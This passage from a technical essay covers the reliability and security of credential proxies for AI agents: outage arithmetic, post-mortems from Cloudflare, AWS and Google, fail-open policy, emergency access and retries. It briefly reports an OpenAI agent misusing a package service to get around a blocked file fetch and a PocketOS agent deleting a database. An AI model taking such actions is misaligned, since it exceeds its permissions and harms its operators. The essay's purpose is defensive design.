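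Decoy credentials can give a faster warning. Hartman proposes a broker that responds to any use of a decoy by revoking all of that agent's credentials, isolating its sessions and alerting the security team. A company could also put a decoy in the proxy's own store, so that a thief who copied the store and tried each key would trigger an alert. The service that receives the decoy has to raise the alert, since the attacker may control the proxy. A careful thief who used only the keys they recognised might avoid the decoy.

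The company should decide in advance who may shut the proxy down and on what evidence. Otherwise, staff may let the work continue after an alert, as they did at OpenAI. If a job produces a report that managers can wait a few hours for, the safest rule is to stop the job automatically after a serious alert and let a person restart it. An automatic stop is harder to justify for a proxy that serves hundreds of agents, because a false alarm would halt all their work.

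## Outages when every call depends on the proxy

An outage of the proxy stops every agent that depends on it, even if the cloud services behind it are working. A faulty update or an expired key can cause an outage without any attack. Too much traffic can also stop a proxy. OpenAI's package service failed in a similar way on 4 July 2026, when agents that had taken it over kept it too busy.

### How much downtime a proxy adds

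Suppose the storage service and the proxy each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The agent needs both, so the two are in series and their availabilities multiply:

both working = 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001, or 99.8001%

downtime = (1 − 0.998001) × 8,760 hours a year = 17.5 hours

Without the proxy, the downtime would be 8.8 hours a year. With a second proxy, the agent loses access only when both proxies are down. If each proxy is down for a share u of the time and they fail independently, both are down for u² of the time. With u = 0.001, that is about 32 seconds a year.

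Real copies are rarely independent. If a fraction b of each proxy's downtime comes from faults that hit both copies at once, then:

both proxies down = b × u + ((1 − b) × u)²

With b at 10%, this comes to about 53 minutes a year, nearly all of it from the first term. A third or fourth copy wouldn't reduce that term.

| Arrangement | Downtime the proxy adds in a year | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|
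| No proxy | None | 8.8 hours |
| One proxy | 8.8 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Two independent proxies | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| Two proxies, 10% shared failures | 53 minutes | 9.6 hours |

The proxy may also need a credential store and an identity service. The agent then depends on four services in series, and if each works 99.9% of the time, total downtime rises to about 35 hours a year. Adding a second proxy as a backup, with no other changes, would still leave about 26 hours.

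An outage affects the nightly report only if it happens while the job is running, and the company can rerun the job in the morning. When hundreds of agents work all day, almost any outage interrupts at least one of them.

Two copies of the proxy can fail together because they load the same configuration, fetch keys from the same store, rely on the same identity service or run in the same region. Large operators have published detailed accounts of outages from each of these causes.

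### One bad file in hundreds of cities

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its core proxy reads each request and applies the customer's security rules, which is also much of what a credential proxy does. Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) traces the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change that gave finer control over access to a database. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file the proxy used to recognise automated visitors. The proxy could accept at most 200 entries in this file and crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

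Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network, so having copies of the proxy in hundreds of cities didn't help. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and at first some of the files were good, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack. The main failure lasted about three hours according to the post-mortem's timeline, or about two hours and ten minutes according to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's recovery plan after the outage.

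Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked likely bots therefore also blocked real people. Running two versions gave only partial protection because both read the same file.

On 5 December, another outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were releasing one change gradually, but switched off a testing tool through a separate system that updates every server within seconds. Switching off the tool exposed a years-old bug in the code.

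Google had a similar failure in June 2025, in the service that checks Google Cloud requests against policies and usage limits. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but this didn't expose the fault, which appeared only when a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds. A company should therefore introduce changes to its proxy's rules as cautiously as changes to its software.

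### Credentials that AWS could not renew

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in the Northern Virginia region, us-east-1. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), an automated system emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Three independent updaters maintained the record, but all three worked from the same series of plans. One updater ran late and overwrote a newer plan with an old one. It had checked only once, before it started, that its plan was current, and Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered check. Another updater then deleted the old plan, which left the record empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

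STS, which issues the nightly report's credential, had two periods of errors and delays, each lasting 88 minutes. Machines that were already running stayed up, so a proxy in that region could have been working normally and still failed to get a credential. A 15-minute credential fetched just before either period began would have expired more than an hour before that period ended.

Expired credentials can also prolong an outage. Some machines in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't renew their credentials in time. AWS automatically tried to replace them but was having trouble launching new machines. It finished restoring the affected systems more than 25 hours after it repaired the DNS record.

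Redshift customers worldwide also temporarily couldn't run queries with their AWS user credentials, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. A company that puts a second proxy in another region should check that the second proxy has no similar hidden dependency on the first region.

### A missing store and a missing key

Cloudflare's Workers KV, a data store, runs independently at each of the company's locations but relied on one central store for its original data. That store failed on 12 June 2025. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, blame an outside cloud provider, probably Google, whose own outage had begun minutes earlier. (This Hartman works at Cloudflare and is not the SANS instructor.) About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a proxy for calls to language models, reached an error rate of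 97%. Copies of a credential proxy in several cities would have the same weakness if they all fetched their keys from one vault.

The gateway to R2, Cloudflare's file storage, is the closest parallel to a credential proxy because it holds the credential for the storage system behind it. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes a routine replacement of that credential. Engineers mistakenly installed the new credential on a development copy of the gateway, then deleted the old one. All writes and about 35% of reads failed for 67 minutes. Fewer reads failed because a cache still held many of the files. Cloudflare now requires engineers to confirm from the logs that the gateway is using the new credential before they delete the old one.

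These accounts can't provide a realistic value for b in the formula, because operators write long post-mortems about failures that their spare copies didn't prevent, and seldom about a single broken machine that no customer noticed. But the accounts suggest that shared failures can last for hours, so a company shouldn't assume that a second copy has solved the problem.

### Keeping the proxy running, and the cost in security

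Running several copies of the proxy is easiest if they are stateless, meaning no copy keeps anything a later request will need. Anthropic built the harness in Managed Agents this way, storing the session's log elsewhere so that a new harness can continue from the last recorded event after a crash. A credential proxy can't be entirely stateless if it counts requests. The nightly rules allow 40 reads per session, and if two copies count separately, a hijacked agent can make 80. A shared counter fixes this, but both copies then depend on it. Allowing 20 reads through each copy avoids the shared counter, but the agent may run out of reads when one copy is down. Every extra copy is also another machine from which an attacker might steal keys.

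If the service that issues credentials is down, a proxy that caches them can keep working until its current credential expires. A proxy that replaces a 15-minute credential five minutes before it expires can continue for between 5 and 15 minutes. With a one-hour credential replaced every half hour, the range is 30 to 60 minutes, which is shorter than the 88-minute periods at AWS. A longer-lived credential would cover such a period, except where AWS's one-hour limit applies. A second route to STS in another region would probably have helped more, since AWS reported the STS errors only in Northern Virginia.

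A cached credential gives a thief more time and can also delay revocation, because the proxy may keep using it after an administrator has withdrawn the agent's access. The administrator can still block the credential at AWS, but other services may accept a token until it expires. Even deletion can take time to work. The storage system behind R2 accepted the old credential for about an hour after engineers deleted it. That delay benefited Cloudflare's customers, but it would also have let a thief keep using the credential.

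Staged changes limit the damage from a bad rule. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, monitors the effect and automatically reverses a change that causes errors. A company with two proxies can update one, run its acceptance test and wait before updating the other. But an hour's wait is too long when someone has just discovered a hijacked session. The company needs a faster route for a few urgent actions, such as ending one session or disabling one key, and it has to test that route. Cloudflare's December outage came from an emergency switch that had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on the type of rule involved.

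Limiting each agent's requests prevents one faulty agent from using all the proxy's capacity. But an attacker who hijacks an agent can use up its allowance, which stops its legitimate work. If that agent's job is to look for security problems, the attacker becomes somewhat harder to detect.

The company should also separate the service that changes the rules from the proxy that applies them. If that service fails, each proxy can keep using its last valid rules, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". But nobody can tighten a rule until the service recovers, so an attacker who has found a gap has a reason to keep the service down. To reduce this risk, the proxy could refuse everything except low-risk reads after a set time without contact, such as four hours. The service that changes the rules also needs limits. Cloudflare (2025) reports that in February 2025, a mistake in handling a complaint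 about one phishing site switched off the whole R2 gateway for 59 minutes.

### Failing closed or failing open

A system that fails closed refuses requests it can't check, while one that fails open lets them through. If the whole proxy is down, the design fails closed automatically, because nothing adds the credential to requests. The company can choose between failing open and failing closed only when part of the proxy fails, such as the source of its rules or the classifier that screens requests.

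Whether to let a request through unchecked during an outage should depend on what it could do. Letting it through costs less on average than blocking it if the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the cost of that harm, is less than the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unchecked request in 1,000 is harmful and blocking a legitimate request costs $50. Reading a log that contains no secrets might do $1,000 of harm at worst, for an average of at most $1. Deleting a database might do $1 million of harm, for an average of $1,000. Compared with the $50 cost of blocking, these averages mean that the log request should go through and the deletion should wait. An agent helping engineers diagnose the outage may also need the log immediately, whereas a deletion is rarely urgent.

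This calculation changes if an attacker can cause the failure. An attacker who overloads the classifier can send a harmful request as soon as the checks stop, so q may be close to 1 for the requests that matter. Then even the log request has an expected cost of $1,000 and should fail closed. Failing open is reasonable only where the possible harm is small or an outsider can't easily disable the check.

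| Request | If the proxy can't get current rules |
|---|---|
| Read a log without secrets | Use the last valid rules, or allow the read if there are none |
| Read a sales file | Use the last valid rules, or refuse |
| Write the nightly report | Use the last valid rules, or refuse and rerun the job later |
| Delete a database or send a payment | Refuse until the current rules are available |

Cloudflare makes a similar distinction between its products. Its services for controlling employees' access fail closed when they can't retrieve a user's identity or the access rules, according to Hartman and Desai. Its bot detection now falls back on an old configuration and, if there isn't one, lets visitors through. Google promises in its report that its checking service will fail open, but doesn't distinguish usage limits from authorisation. Failing open on a usage limit may cost Google some money,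 but failing open on authorisation could expose customers' data.

Failing open weakened security during Cloudflare's June outage. To keep visitors from getting stuck, engineers switched off part of Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots. Until they restored that part, anyone with a valid Turnstile token could reuse it.

Neither policy helps when a checking component is running but returns wrong results. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. In October the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The proxy should therefore test new rules on a few known cases before loading them. For example, it could check that the nightly agent can still read yesterday's sales file but not the payroll.

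### Emergency access for people

Someone has to be able to repair the proxy when it is down. Engineers call this kind of emergency access "break glass," after the glass on a fire alarm. At Cloudflare, it lets certain employees raise their own privileges to deal with a serious incident.

Such access is useless if it depends on whatever has failed. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, and it admits that these kept staff away from tools they needed during both of its late-2025 outages. In June of that year, an emergency control for disconnecting its WARP software from the network failed because it relied on Workers KV. The company has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

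The company with the nightly report could keep an emergency account with a hardware key that two named employees can reach. Signing in shouldn't require the proxy, its vault or the company's usual login service. An emergency account only at AWS wouldn't cover every outage, because in October some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website even with a root credential. The company should know in advance which repairs can wait until AWS recovers and which need another route.

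An emergency account is a powerful, permanent credential outside the proxy, the kind the design is meant to eliminate. The company can reduce the danger by storing the key offline, sending an alert whenever anyone uses it and reviewing every action afterwards. Regular drills also show whether the alert works.

Agents shouldn't have emergency access, even though they could sometimes make a repair faster than a person. An agent can't reliably tell a real emergency from a fake one described in a prompt injection, and an attacker could cause a small outage to make the agent use its extra privileges. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database while trying to fix an ordinary credential problem. An agent can still help by reading logs and drafting commands for an engineer to check and run.

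### What agents do when calls fail

The simplest response to a failed call is to retry it, but many programs retrying at once can keep a service down. Suppose 200 agents each make a request every ten seconds, or 20 requests a second in total. If each agent retries every second during an outage, the proxy gets ten times its normal traffic while it is restarting. Retries at several levels also multiply. If the model calls a tool three times, the tool calls a library three times on each call, and the library makes three attempts each time, one action produces 27 requests.

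Google's outage lasted longer for this reason. Engineers disabled the faulty code within 40 minutes, but in one large region, the restarting programs all contacted the same database and overloaded it. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. At AWS, after DynamoDB recovered, a system that manages physical servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them, and it put them back in the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. They finished about three hours after the original repair.

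The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and to add some randomness, so that programs don't all retry at the same moment. After the nth failure, a program might wait a random time of up to 2ⁿ seconds, with a maximum of one minute. Ordinary code should enforce these waits and limit the number of attempts. In Managed Agents, the harness reports a failed container to Claude as an error, and Claude decides whether to retry. This is useful when a different approach might work, but a model can't protect a shared proxy well if it can't detect how many other agents are retrying.

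A call can take effect even when the agent sees it fail. For example, the proxy might forward a payment and then crash before it returns the bank's confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. Engineers avoid this with idempotent operations, which have the same effect whether a program performs them once or several times. Saving the same report under the same name is idempotent. A payment becomes idempotent if the agent attaches a unique number to it and the bank ignores any later request with that number.

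The proxy's rules have to allow for harmless retries. The nightly agent is allowed to write its report only once per session, so if the confirmation gets lost, the proxy would refuse a second attempt. It could accept a repeat whose contents have the same hash as the first. For operations that aren't safe to repeat, the agent should check the current state before trying again. A job with several steps should also save its progress and leave deletion until last, so that an outage can't interrupt it after the old data is deleted but before the new copy exists.

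An agent may also respond to a failure by looking for another way to finish, as an OpenAI agent did when it couldn't retrieve a file and tried to misuse the package service to get online. An unclear error makes this more likely. If the proxy returns "access denied" during an outage, the agent may reasonably conclude that it has the wrong credential and search for a better one. The message should instead distinguish between these cases:

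- A rule forbids the request, and the agent should not try to get around it.
- A person has to approve the request first.
- The proxy is temporarily unavailable, and the agent may try again after a stated time.
- The proxy sent the request but doesn't know the result, so the agent should check before repeating it.

A determined or hijacked agent can ignore a clear message, so the network must stay closed and the agent must have no other credentials, even during an outage. Engineers shouldn't open a direct connection or paste in a key to get work moving again. After a fixed number of failures, the program that started the nightly job should stop it and leave the rerun to an employee in the morning.
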